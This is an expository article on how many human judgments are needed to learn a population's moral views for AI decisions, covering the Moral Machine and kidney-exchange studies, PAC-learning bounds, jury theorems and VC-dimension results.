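# How many judgments are needed to teach an AI system a population's moral views

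## What does it mean to learn a population's moral judgments?

Some decisions that software makes raise moral questions. A program that matches kidney donors with patients may find two equally large sets of transplants that save different people, and a driverless car's software may have to weigh a risk to a pedestrian against a risk to a passenger. One proposal is to ask many people about sample cases, learn from their answers how they would judge other cases, and combine the results into one policy for the machine. Research on this proposal draws on machine learning, which predicts new cases from old ones, and social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

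A *dilemma* is a description of a choice between two or more options. A *respondent* is a person who answers one or more dilemmas, and a *comparison* is a single answer in which a respondent judges which of two options is preferable. The *sample complexity* of a method is the number of respondents, dilemmas or answers it needs to reach a stated error with a stated confidence.

### From answers to a policy

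Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) outlined the idea in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*. People would judge a set of dilemmas, researchers would describe each dilemma by its morally relevant features, and a standard learning program would extend the judgments to dilemmas nobody had judged. Since people disagree about which features matter most, one option was to model each person's values separately and combine the models by voting. Conitzer and colleagues also argued that such a system could be morally better than the people it learned from, because combining many people's judgments should cancel out mistakes peculiar to one person.

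Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned the outline into a working procedure with four steps:

1. **Data collection.** Respondents compare pairs of options, perhaps a few dozen pairs each.
2. **Learning.** From each respondent's comparisons, a program fits a *voter model*, a statistical model that predicts that person's answers to dilemmas the person never saw.
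3. **Summarization.** The program merges the voter models into a single model of the whole group.
4. **Aggregation.** When a new dilemma arises, the system uses the summary to work out how the respondents would rank the options, and then applies a *voting rule*, a fixed procedure for turning many rankings into one choice.

They meant the vote as a last resort, for cases that neither a technical solution nor the law can settle. Schemes in which voter models vote on each new dilemma are called *virtual democracy*.

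Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website that Awad, Dsouza and colleagues describe in *The Moral Machine Experiment*. A visitor sees a driverless car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group of one to five characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves. The 20 kinds of character include a girl, a male executive, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. The visitor clicks on the outcome they judge preferable, and a session consists of 13 such dilemmas.

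Each option becomes a list of 22 numbers, because a learning program can't use the picture. Twenty of them count the characters of each kind. Another records whether the group is in the car or on the road, and the last records whether it is crossing legally, illegally or with no signal either way. An option that kills a man, a woman and a boy in the car becomes "passengers, no legal status, one man, one woman, one boy" and seventeen zeros. The system can't consider anything outside the list. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that the list can be criticized for including gender and profession, which perhaps should not decide who lives, and for leaving out probabilities and degrees of harm.

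Their voter model gives each respondent a weight for every feature. The *utility* of an option, a number for how good that person considers it, is the weighted sum of its features plus random noise. If *w* is the list of weights and *x* and *z* are the feature lists of two options, the chance that the respondent prefers *x* is Φ(*w*·(*x* − *z*)), where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. The program picks the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable. It then averages the weights over all respondents, and at decision time it takes the option with the highest utility under the averaged weights. They proved that, for models of this form, most familiar voting rules would accept that option. Averaging makes the decision faster, which matters because a car about to crash has no time to evaluate a million models.

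The data set held 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 per person. Each person's model had more weights than that, and Noothigattu and colleagues doubted that 14 answers were enough to build truly accurate voter models.

### When a poll is enough

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) develops a way to break ties between equally large sets of transplants. The researchers first asked 100 people what a kidney policy morally ought to take into account, and kept the three most popular kinds of answer: age, health-related behaviour and general health. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had taken one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or a skin cancer in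 remission.

That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 types of patient and 28 possible pairs, so Freedman and colleagues asked each of 289 people about all 28 and collected 8,092 comparisons. Each person took seven minutes on average. Respondents chose the young, healthy, light-drinking patient in 94.0% of the comparisons in which that type appeared, and the old, heavy-drinking patient with the cancer history in 6.4%. Because everyone judged every pair, one can look up what these 289 people thought about any pair in the data.

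Freedman and colleagues used the *Bradley–Terry model* to convert percentages into scores. Each type *i* has a positive score *p*ᵢ, and the chance that a respondent prefers *i* to *j* is *p*ᵢ/(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). In terms of utilities *u*, this is the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−β(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ))), where a larger β means that people pick the option with the higher utility more reliably. The favourite type scored 1 and the runner-up, the same patient but with a history of cancer, scored 0.236, so under the model, the chance that a respondent prefers the favourite is 1/1.236, or 81%.

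They also fitted a simpler version in which the score depends only on the three attributes. In this version, old age multiplies a patient's score by about 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and the cancer history by 0.29. The published table appears to list the scores against the wrong patient types, since they match the products of these multipliers only when read in order of type number. Read that way, the simpler version ranks the eight types exactly as the direct scores do, using three numbers instead of seven free scores. A formula of this kind can also give an answer for a pair that nobody compared.

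How many people does a plain poll take? Suppose the aim is to know how a population splits on a single dilemma. Draw *m* respondents at random, ask each of them once, and compute the share who choose the first option. By the Hoeffding bound, a standard inequality about averages, the chance that this share misses the true one by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2*m*ε²). Setting that chance equal to a tolerated chance of failure δ and solving for *m* gives

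*m* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 5 percentage points (ε = 0.05) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is ln(40)/0.005, or about 738 respondents, regardless of the population's size. Reducing the error to at most 1 point raises the number to 18,445, while increasing the confidence to 99% at the original 5 points raises it only to 1,060. The usual margin-of-error formula gives about 385 instead of 738 because it relies on an approximation that is good for large samples. The Hoeffding bound is more conservative and holds for every sample size.

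By the same bound, 289 random respondents would be enough to estimate the split on any one kidney question to within 8 points, and on all 28 at once to within about 11 points. But the 289 were paid workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, and Freedman and colleagues warn that they may not represent the general population. Any difference between the people who answer and the population is *sampling bias*. The bound does not account for it, and it does not shrink as more of the same sort of people answer.

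### Why polling runs out

The kidney study was deliberately small. Freedman and colleagues point out that a real exchange would need more than two values for an attribute such as age. Ten age brackets, five levels of drinking and ten health conditions would already make 500 types of patient and 124,750 pairs.

Polling people separately on each dilemma is much less practical for the Moral Machine. Twelve of the 13 dilemmas in a session are drawn from about 26 million possibilities, so a visitor will almost never see the same one twice. Awad and colleagues report 39.61 million decisions, more than Noothigattu and colleagues used. Spread evenly, that is about one and a half answers per dilemma, while a poll requires 738. (The actual spread was uneven. Each session had two dilemmas about age and two about humans and pets, but the age dilemmas used only 461 line-ups of characters and the others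 used 193,038.) A separate poll on every dilemma would take about 19 billion answers. The limit of 26 million is also artificial, because recording ages in years or adding probabilities of injury would produce far more dilemmas.

The difficulty is getting enough answers from each person, more than finding enough people. To cover *K* dilemmas at once, the polling formula becomes ln(2*K*/δ)/(2ε²), which grows so slowly with *K* that 4,153 random respondents would be enough to estimate all 26 million splits to within 5 points. But each respondent would have to answer all 26 million questions, which would take more than twelve years without a break at the kidney survey's pace of four a minute.

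So the system needs verdicts on dilemmas that nobody answered, and the quality of those verdicts depends on *generalization*, which is how well what a method learned from the sample holds for new dilemmas and for people who were not asked. Training language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback raises the same difficulty. People compare pairs of replies to a prompt, a program learns from their choices to score replies, and further training makes the language model more likely to give replies with high scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) says the learned scores must generalize to new replies, to new prompts, and from the people who gave ratings to the wider population of users. For moral dilemmas, the counterparts are new options, new dilemmas and people who were not asked. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024)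 puts juries, legislatures and language-model training into one mathematical framework because, in each, a small sample of people and issues has to represent a population and a range of issues too large to survey in full.

No method can generalize without some assumption about the form that moral judgments take. Noothigattu and colleagues assumed a weighted sum of features. The set of policies from which a method may choose is its *rule class*. A common measure of how flexible a class is, the *VC dimension*, is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. More flexible classes require more answers. If somebody writes down a policy for two-option dilemmas before seeing any data, 738 answers are enough to estimate within 5 points how often the population agrees with it, whether there are 28 dilemmas or 26 million, provided each answer comes from a randomly drawn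 person on a randomly drawn dilemma. If the method instead searches a rule class for the policy that fits the answers best, this calculation no longer applies to the chosen policy, which, as Qiu explains, may fit the accidents of the sample better than it fits the population. A more flexible class offers more chances for such a fluke, so more answers are needed to rule it out.

### Two things one might be trying to learn

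Researchers have used two standards for what counts as an error, and the number of judgments needed depends on which one they chose.

Under one standard, every dilemma has a correct answer, which people see imperfectly. Zhang and Conitzer (2019), in *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents' Judgments*, assume that there is one correct rule and that each of *m* respondents holds a distorted copy of it. Each respondent answers ℓ randomly drawn dilemmas according to that copy. A learning method succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a policy that differs from the correct rule on at most a share ε of dilemmas. Zhang and Conitzer allow that the correct moral rule may be only a "useful fiction" that lets the analysis proceed.

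Under the other standard, the target is the population's division of opinion. Qiu scores a policy by the share of the population that agrees with it on each dilemma, averaged over dilemmas and weighted by their importance. If people split 60 to 40 on every dilemma, a policy that always sides with the majority scores 60%, and no policy can do better. If the majority happens to be right, under Zhang and Conitzer's standard the same policy would be perfect and the 40% would be mistaken. People's answers are the same in both cases, so asking the same people the same questions again would expose careless replies but could not show whether a lasting split reflects disagreement or error.

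People who train language models have mostly taken the first view without much argument. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that the standard methods assume everybody's choices reflect one true scoring function, with some noise. Halpern and colleagues accept that this has worked on tasks where raters largely agree, but object to it where ideas of correct behaviour differ between cultures and backgrounds. The first view is natural for questions of fact, and researchers have long studied voting as a way of finding the truth. It is harder to defend when the question is whether a 30-year-old should get a kidney before a 70-year-old, since nobody has an independent way to check the supposed right answer.

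The choice also affects how to handle *framing effects*, which are changes in people's answers caused by how a dilemma is presented rather than by what is at stake. Conitzer and colleagues (2017) observed that a system meant to mirror people's judgments would have to reproduce these effects, while one meant to judge coherently might have to avoid them.

Once disagreement is real, the voting rule matters too. With two options there is little to argue about, because the usual rules all follow the majority. With three they can part ways, as a small example from the 2024 paper by Conitzer and colleagues demonstrates. Twenty-three voters rank the options A, B and C:

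| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The *Borda count* gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, here C, and passes its ballots on to the voters' next choices, after which A beats B by 12 to 11. A *pairwise-majority rule* follows the head-to-head majorities whenever they form a consistent ranking. Here they form a cycle, because A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. A method called ranked pairs removes the cycle by dropping the narrowest victory, A's over B, and B wins. The table already contains every voter's full ranking, so asking these 23 people more questions could not decide among the three winners.

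## How many people and dilemmas are needed if there is one right answer?

If every dilemma has a right answer that people see imperfectly, the task is to recover one correct rule from many flawed versions of it. The theory starts from an easier case called *PAC learning* ("probably approximately correct"), which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A single teacher who knows the rule perfectly labels randomly drawn cases, and the learner picks a rule from the rule class that agrees with every label.

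A rule that is wrong on more than a share ε of cases can agree with all *N* labels only by luck, and the chance of that is less than exp(−ε*N*). Write |*C*| for the number of rules in the class. The chance that any bad rule survives is then at most |*C*|·exp(−ε*N*), and setting this equal to δ gives

*N* = ln(|*C*|/δ) / ε.

For 1,000 rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 100 labels. A class of a million rules needs only 169, because the number of labels grows with the logarithm of the class size. The formula doesn't apply to infinite classes, where the number of labels depends on the VC dimension instead. A class of yes/no rules is learnable in this sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite, as Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) recall in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*.

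### One rule, many noisy copies

Zhang and Conitzer replace the perfect teacher with a crowd of *m* respondents, who each judge ℓ random dilemmas. Every rule gives one of two verdicts on each dilemma. Each respondent has a noisy copy of the correct rule, *c*\*, and always follows it. The copies are themselves rules in the class, drawn independently from one distribution. The data given to the learning method identify who gave each answer.

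The *distance* between two rules is the share of dilemmas on which their verdicts differ. The general definition of success allows a distance of up to ε from *c*\*, but the theorems cover only finite classes and exact recovery, which means the method must return *c*\* itself. Without noise, everyone holds the same copy, so one respondent is enough and the model reduces to PAC learning.

Here, each person's errors repeat across their answers. A respondent whose copy leaves out age will ignore age in every answer, so asking that person more questions shows their copy more clearly but doesn't correct it.

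Zhang and Conitzer give an example with three respondents and nine answers. They call the features only *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, but suppose these record whether a kidney patient is young, drinks little and is otherwise healthy, and respondents are asked whether the patient should get priority. The rules in the class are conjunctions, which give priority to patients who have every feature on some list.

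| Patient | Young | Light drinker | Otherwise healthy | Alice | Bob | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | not asked |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | not asked | yes |
| 4 | no | no | yes | not asked | no | no |

Alice's answers fit the rule "young", Bob's fit "young and otherwise healthy", and Charlie's fit either "light drinker" or "young and light drinker".

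One way to combine them is to choose the conjunction that conflicts with the fewest of the nine answers. This gives "young", which conflicts only with what Bob and Charlie said about patient 1. Another way is to take the majority verdict on each patient and then choose the conjunction that conflicts with the fewest of these four verdicts. This gives a tie between "young", "light drinker", "young and light drinker" and "young and otherwise healthy", with one conflict each, so the outcome depends on how one breaks the tie. The results differ because the respondents split 2 to 1 over patient 1 but were unanimous about the others, and taking majorities first ignores that difference.

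### Choosing the rule with the fewest conflicts

Theorem 1 in Zhang and Conitzer's paper covers the method that minimizes conflicts with the individual answers. It depends on two properties of the noise.

The *gap* α measures how much closer a noisy copy is, on average, to the correct rule than to any other rule. If copies differ from the correct rule on 20% of dilemmas on average, and from every other rule on at least 30%, the gap is 0.1. The *spread* *s* measures how much the distance between a copy and any fixed rule varies from person to person. (Formally, *s* is a sub-Gaussian parameter, so the probability of a large deviation is at most the standard bound for a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*.) Distances lie between 0 and 1, so *s* never needs to exceed ½. If no copy is further than γ from the correct rule, *s* is at most γ.

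Up to constant factors, the rule with the fewest conflicts is the correct one with probability at least 1 − δ if

*m* ≥ *s*²·ln(|*C*|/δ) / α² and *m*ℓ ≥ ln(|*C*|/δ) / α².

The proof bounds two sampling errors. The first arises because each person answers only a few random dilemmas. With enough answers in total, the Hoeffding bound keeps every rule's observed conflict rate within α/6 of the rate those same people would produce if they answered every dilemma. The second arises because the noise in a small group's answers can lean one way by chance. With enough people, a similar bound keeps the group's conflict rate with every rule within α/6 of the long-run average. Together the two errors shift any rule's conflict rate by at most α/3. The correct rule's long-run conflict rate is α lower than each rival's, and the errors can narrow that gap by at most α/3 for the correct rule and α/3 for the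 rival, so its observed rate is still lower by at least α/3.

The constants in this proof give 18·ln(4|*C*|/δ)/α² answers in total and 72*s*²·ln(4|*C*|/δ)/α² people. With 1,000 rules, a gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 20,322 answers, compared with about 100 from a perfect teacher. Having a million rules would raise the total only to 32,756, while halving the gap to 0.05 would quadruple the total. The size of the class therefore matters much less than how easily the correct rule can be distinguished from its nearest rival despite the noise.

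The number of people needed to supply these 20,322 answers depends on the spread. In the worst case, *s* = ½, the two formulas give the same number, so 20,322 people can answer one dilemma each. This is Zhang and Conitzer's corollary that one answer per person is enough if there are enough people. It holds whenever there is a gap, because *s* = ½ is always a valid choice. If people's copies are more alike and *s* is 0.1, 813 people giving 25 answers each are also enough. In general, under the bound, each person can answer up to 1/(4*s*²) questions without raising the total number of answers needed. Beyond that point, the number of people limits accuracy, and asking the same people more questions doesn't help.

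### Learning each person's rule, then voting

Virtual democracy instead works out each respondent's own rule from that person's answers alone. It then applies all of these rules to every possible dilemma, and the final policy is the majority verdict on each one. Theorem 2 concerns a version of this method.

Two conditions replace the gap. Any two rules in the class must differ on at least a share *a* of dilemmas, and on every single dilemma a randomly drawn copy must agree with the correct rule with probability at least ½ + θ. If |*D*| is the number of possible dilemmas, the method then needs, up to constants,

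*m* ≥ ln(|*D*|/δ) / θ² people and ℓ ≥ ln(|*C*|·ln|*D*| / (θδ)) / *a* answers from each.

The first formula comes from the argument behind the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785: if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, a large enough majority is almost certainly right. Here the majority has to be right on all |*D*| dilemmas at once, which adds only a logarithmic term. The second formula is essentially the PAC formula, applied to each respondent as the perfect teacher of their own copy.

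Unlike the fewest-conflicts method, voting requires a finite set of dilemmas. Voting's advantage is that *a* doesn't depend on the noise and is positive for any finite class in which no two rules are equivalent, whereas α can fail to exist. Zhang and Conitzer give the extreme case of noise that turns each rule into one particular other rule, so that everyone holds the same wrong copy and there is no positive gap. Voting would fail here too, because the chance of agreeing with the correct rule is zero on any dilemma where the shared copy is wrong.

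### Rules that weigh features

Much smaller numbers are possible when the form of the rule is known. Zhang and Conitzer consider rules that give each of *n* features a weight of +1 or −1 and decide by the sign of the weighted sum. They give the example of an exam of true-or-false questions that several examiners mark only as pass or fail. Each examiner has a slightly wrong answer key, and the aim is to reconstruct the right one. Similarly, each person judges by an imperfect copy of the correct rule. At noise rate η, each weight in that copy is taken from the correct rule with probability 1 − η and is otherwise chosen by a coin toss.

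The method behind Theorem 3 pools everyone's answers and considers each feature separately. It gives a feature the weight +1 if the feature's sign matches the verdict more often than not, and −1 otherwise. A single feature changes the verdict only when the others nearly balance, which happens in a share of dilemmas of order 1/√*n*. Noise reduces this signal to order (1 − η)/√*n*, so detecting it takes about *n*/(1 − η)² answers. The theorem assumes that the features are independent and follow the same symmetric distribution.

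The Moral Machine data that Noothigattu and colleagues used has 22 features. The table sets *n* = 22, η = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, with all hidden constants equal to one:

| Method | Formula for total answers | People | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored (Theorem 3) | *n*·ln(*n*/δ) / (1 − η)² | 24 | 540 |
| Fewest conflicts (Theorem 1) | *n*²·ln(1/δ) / (1 − η)² | up to 5,800 | 5,800 |
| Learn, then vote (Theorem 2) | *n*^3.5·ln(*n*/((1 − η)δ)) / (1 − η)² | 5,800 | 1.35 million |

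Only the ratios are meaningful, and even they are rough because the hidden constants may differ between methods. Compared with the tailored method, the fewest-conflicts method needs about 11 times as many answers, and voting needs about 2,500 times as many.

Voting needs so many judgments for two reasons. It has to recover the complete rule of each of 5,800 people, from more than 200 answers each, and it has to be right even on the hardest dilemmas, where the features almost balance and each voter is right only slightly more often than chance. These numbers suffice for exact recovery, so they don't prove that voting would do poorly with less data. They do suggest that modeling every person accurately is an inefficient way to find a shared truth. The Moral Machine's 14 or so answers per person are few for modeling each voter, but the tailored method could pool them across people.

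To calculate a specific number of people, we can assume that each feature is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and that each person answers one question. At the same noise rate, the sign of a feature whose correct weight is +1 then matches the verdict 8.4 percentage points more often than it clashes. By the Hoeffding bound, about 1,720 people are enough to get all 22 weights right with 95% confidence.

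No other method could do much better. Theorem 5 states that even somebody who knew every respondent's exact copy would need a number of people of order ln(*n*/δ)/(1 − η)², so asking each person more questions can't make up for having too few people. Theorem 6 states that if each person gives one answer, the total number of answers must be at least of order *n*/(1 − η)², provided the noise doesn't drown out the signal altogether. The proof uses the fact that there are *n* yes/no weights to learn and each noisy answer gives very little information about them. This lower bound is smaller than the number known to suffice by a factor of ln(*n*/δ), a gap that Zhang and Conitzer suspect comes from a weakness in their proof technique.

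In this setting, the total number of answers needed is about the same whether 24 people answer 22 dilemmas each or 540 people answer one each. If recruiting is expensive and questions are cheap, a researcher should recruit fewer people, down to the minimum number, and ask each one more questions. Raising the noise level η from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies both the minimum number of people and the total number of answers by 25, to about 610 people and 13,400 answers.

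This fits real moral data only in part. The linear form works for comparisons if its inputs are the differences between the two options' features, and these differences are distributed symmetrically around zero when the options are drawn at random. But the features of a Moral Machine dilemma aren't independent, since a group holds at most five characters and each extra girl leaves less room for anyone else. A more serious problem is that weights of +1 and −1 show only whether a feature counts for or against an option, so the rule can't count a child's life for more than a dog's.

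Theorem 4 allows whole-number weights up to a fixed size and has the same growth rates when features follow independent normal distributions. It assumes that noise can reverse a weight's sign but not change its size. In moral disagreements, people often agree on the sign but not the size. For example, two people may agree that youth should count in a patient's favour but disagree about how much.

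### Does there have to be a correct rule?

All of these theorems assume that a correct rule exists and belongs to a finite class that the researcher has chosen. The finite class is the less serious restriction because rounding each of 22 weights to ten levels gives 10²² rules, and the natural logarithm of that is only about 51. But with so many rules, the gap α is small because neighbouring rules disagree on very few dilemmas, and the required number of answers grows with 1/α². A researcher who could accept a nearly correct rule would have no reason to collect the extra answers needed for exact recovery.

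If the right answer is outside the class of rules the system can learn, more data will not help the system learn it. A class of conjunctions, for example, cannot express the view that youth matters only when two patients are equally ill. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* argues more generally that aggregating people's views cannot bypass deep normative commitments, and choosing the features and the form of the rule involves such commitments.

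The existence of moral truth has long been disputed, which is why Zhang and Conitzer allow the correct rule to be a useful fiction. For the fewest-conflicts method, the proof of Theorem 1 relies on moral truth only for the claim that the correct rule has the lowest expected conflict rate by a margin of α. The same proof works if *c*\* is instead defined as the rule that conflicts least with the population's answers, and respondents are a random sample of that population. The result is then a summary of the population's opinion. The next section covers bounds that assume no right answer from the start.

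The fiction of one right answer is less useful for arguing that the crowd's rule deserves to be followed because it is probably correct. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out that the jury theorem requires moral facts, yet uncertainty about whether such facts exist is a main reason for asking the public instead of experts. A second difficulty is that experts could also use the theorem, by voting among themselves.

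Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, conclude that crowdsourcing doesn't give sufficient grounds for believing an AI system's output on questions where reasonable people disagree. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) allows the facts a group judges to depend on people's minds. Even a socially constructed moral standard would do, provided it exists before the group decides.

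### When a culture shares the error

If there is a moral truth and a whole culture is wrong about part of it, the first assumption to fail is independence. The model treats each respondent's copy as an independent draw around the truth, but people who grew up with the same stories, laws and religion will tend to make the same mistakes, even without talking to each other. Secret ballots stop voters from influencing one another, but votes with a common cause are still correlated, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

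Even modest correlation between voters removes most of the benefit of adding more of them. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that the vote share of *m* voters with correlation γ is only as stable as that of *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)γ) independent voters. At γ = 0.1, a thousand voters would be equivalent to about ten independent ones, and so would the 1.3 million people in the Moral Machine data. If the influence that voters share never makes the typical voter more likely to be wrong than right, the majority still converges on the right answer, though more slowly. If it sometimes does, no number of voters removes the risk of error.

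Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, calculates how much shared influence a majority vote can tolerate. Each voter in the model copies an "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise judges independently. Let Δ be the margin by which people judging independently favour the right option over any other. If π is below Δ/(1 + Δ), the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

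With two options and people who are right 65% of the time, Δ = 0.3 and the threshold is 23%. For a leader no better or worse than everyone else, that corresponds to a correlation between votes of only about 0.05. Below the threshold, adding voters still helps. In Karge's example, with five options, Δ = 0.3, π = 0.1 and a leader who is right half the time, 100 voters are guaranteed a success rate of only 48%, but 1,000 voters are guaranteed practically 100%. Above the threshold, a larger electorate makes the wrong result more certain whenever the leader is wrong. For example, if people copy a wrong leader 30% of the time, only 0.7 × 65% = 45.5% of votes go to the right option.

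Within one culture, the remaining differences between people may well be independent, but the copies then cluster around the culture's rule instead of the correct one, so the gap condition fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general tension. Holding more shared causes fixed makes independence more plausible, but makes it less plausible that people are always more often right than wrong. A jury theorem that allows for both shared causes and misleading circumstances has a more modest conclusion. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the chance that they are neutral. If a culture misleads its members on 20% of dilemmas and helps them on the rest, even a very large crowd will be right on only 80%.

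If a culture's moral rule is mistaken, Zhang and Conitzer's method still recovers that rule from the crowd's answers, with growing confidence. The answers would look the same if the rule were correct, so the data can't reveal the mistake.

Asking people from many cultures could help if the cultures' errors are independent of each other, though it would not correct an error shared by all of humanity. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) summarizes jury theorems in which majorities still track the truth if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows, and in which negative dependence between groups can make majorities more accurate. *More, better or different?* (2024) raises the possibility of choosing jurors whose views rest on different basic moral foundations, to reduce the correlation between them. If everyone within a culture held the same moral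 views, the lower bound on people would become a lower bound on cultures, and the 24 people in the example above would have to be 24 cultures that err independently.

### Respondents of uneven reliability

In Zhang and Conitzer's model, everyone is perfectly self-consistent, and everyone's copy comes from the same distribution. Real respondents sometimes get tired and click the wrong button, and some are more careful than others.

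The fewest-conflicts method can still work when people make random slips, but it needs more answers. If each answer has an independent chance *r* of being reversed, the gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*r*, so the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2*r*)². A 10% slip rate therefore requires 56% more answers. Learning each person's rule is more sensitive to slips, because once a respondent slips there may be no rule that fits all of their answers.

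*Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (Heinecke and Reyzin, 2019) drops the assumption of self-consistency and lets each person have their own error rate. If the average error rate is *e*, a simple method that asks people at random needs, up to constants, 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many answers as it would if every answer were correct. With an average error rate of 40%, that is 25 times as many.

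Their algorithm first asks many people about only a small set of cases and takes majority votes, which produces labels that are almost certainly right. By their bound, asking 265 people per case keeps the chance of a wrong majority below 1% when the average error rate is 40%. The algorithm then tests respondents against these labels to find the most reliable ones, and has only those people label the rest.

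This works well for the example of identifying cat breeds, where a few people in any large crowd know the answer. The second step is troubling for moral questions. The "reliable" respondents are those who agree most often with the majority, so the algorithm would let the most conventional people in the sample make the remaining decisions and, if the majority shares an error, would exclude the people who don't make it.

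An older approach, which goes back to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, uses how often respondents agree to estimate each one's reliability without a set of trusted labels. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) restates the main condition, which is that there are at least three informative respondents whose errors are independent given the truth.

Suppose, in the simplest case, that three people are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, whichever answer is correct. The first and second will agree on 74% of cases, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Subtracting the rate of disagreement from the rate of agreement gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The square root of 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 is 0.8, which is the first person's rate of right answers minus their rate of wrong ones, so they are right 90% of the time. We can therefore calculate the first person's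 accuracy from agreement rates alone, and the other two people's accuracy in the same way.

If each respondent's accuracy is known, the best way to combine their votes is to weight each vote by the logarithm of its odds of being right. Respondents who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time get weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85, so the two weaker respondents together just outvote the strongest. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2021), in *Aggregating Binary Judgments Ranked by Accuracy*, study how to combine votes when only the respondents' accuracy ranking is known.

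This approach also fails when people share an error, because two people with the same prejudice often agree and so look accurate. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) discusses the Dawid–Skene model alongside a growing body of research that does not assume a single true label and treats systematic differences between people as differences in perspective and values.

### When several answers are right

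A dilemma may also have more than one acceptable answer. Hanneke and colleagues study the case of a single target rule that assigns each case a set of at most *k* correct answers, of which the learner has to produce only one. Learning is difficult here because a respondent who picks one option shows that it is acceptable but gives no information about the others.

If the number of possible answers is finite and the class is learnable at all, a learner who sees every correct answer for each case needs on the order of 1/ε cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. A learner who sees only one correct answer per case can need on the order of (1/ε)^*k* cases, and Hanneke and colleagues prove that no method can improve on that exponent in the worst case. For *k* = 2 and ε = 0.05, the two numbers are 20 and 400, before constant factors.

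Some classes of moral rules can be learned if respondents list every acceptable option in each case, but not if they only choose one. One of the paper's examples has three options. Under every rule but one, option 1 is always acceptable, along with either option 2 or option 3 depending on the case. Under the remaining rule, options 2 and 3 are always acceptable and option 1 never is. If respondents never choose option 1, their choices can't reveal which kind of rule is correct, however many people answer. A single respondent who knows the rule could settle this by saying whether option 1 is acceptable.

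## How many judgments are needed when people disagree?

Even if there is no correct rule to recover, one can look for the policy that matches people's judgments most often. In Qiu's framework, this is a sampling problem. Each entry in the sample is a randomly drawn person's answer to a randomly drawn dilemma, and important dilemmas are more likely to be drawn. Nobody has to answer more than one dilemma.

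The policy must come from a class of rules chosen in advance. For a language model, this class is the set of behaviours that training can produce. When the class is limited, a policy's verdict on one dilemma can restrict its verdicts on others. Qiu points out that people could be unanimous on each of two dilemmas even though no policy in the class gives both verdicts. But these restrictions also allow a method to generalize to dilemmas that people haven't judged.

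### How flexible is the rule class?

The VC dimension measures how loosely a class ties dilemmas together. Suppose a rule chooses between two patients by weighing youth and health, and consider three dilemmas:

- a younger patient against an older one who is equally healthy
- a healthier patient against a sicker one of the same age
- a younger, healthier patient against an older, sicker one

By changing the signs of its two weights, the rule can give any combination of verdicts on the first two dilemmas. But if it favours the younger patient in one and the healthier patient in the other, it must favour the patient with both advantages in the third. It can produce only six of the eight possible patterns of verdicts. No other set of three dilemmas allows all eight either, so the VC dimension is 2. In general, rules that compare two options by a weighted sum of *n* features have VC dimension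 *n*. If a class allows every combination of verdicts, its VC dimension is the number of dilemmas, which is about 26 million for the Moral Machine.

The VC dimension matters because it limits how many patterns of answers a class can produce, a result called Sauer's lemma. There are about 10³⁰¹ ways to answer 1,000 two-option dilemmas, but a class with VC dimension 22 can produce at most about 10⁴⁶ of them. Fewer patterns mean fewer possible flukes. As the sample grows, the probability of each fluke shrinks faster than the number of possible flukes grows, so flukes eventually become unlikely. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the same lemma to prove a bound for AI systems meant to reflect diverse preferences.

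### The bound for two options

Let *d* be the VC dimension. Qiu's Theorem 1 guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every policy in the class has an agreement rate in the sample within ε of its rate in the population, provided that

*m* ≥ (*c*/ε²) · *d* · (ln *d* + ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)).

Here *m* is the number of people, who give one answer each, and *c* is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

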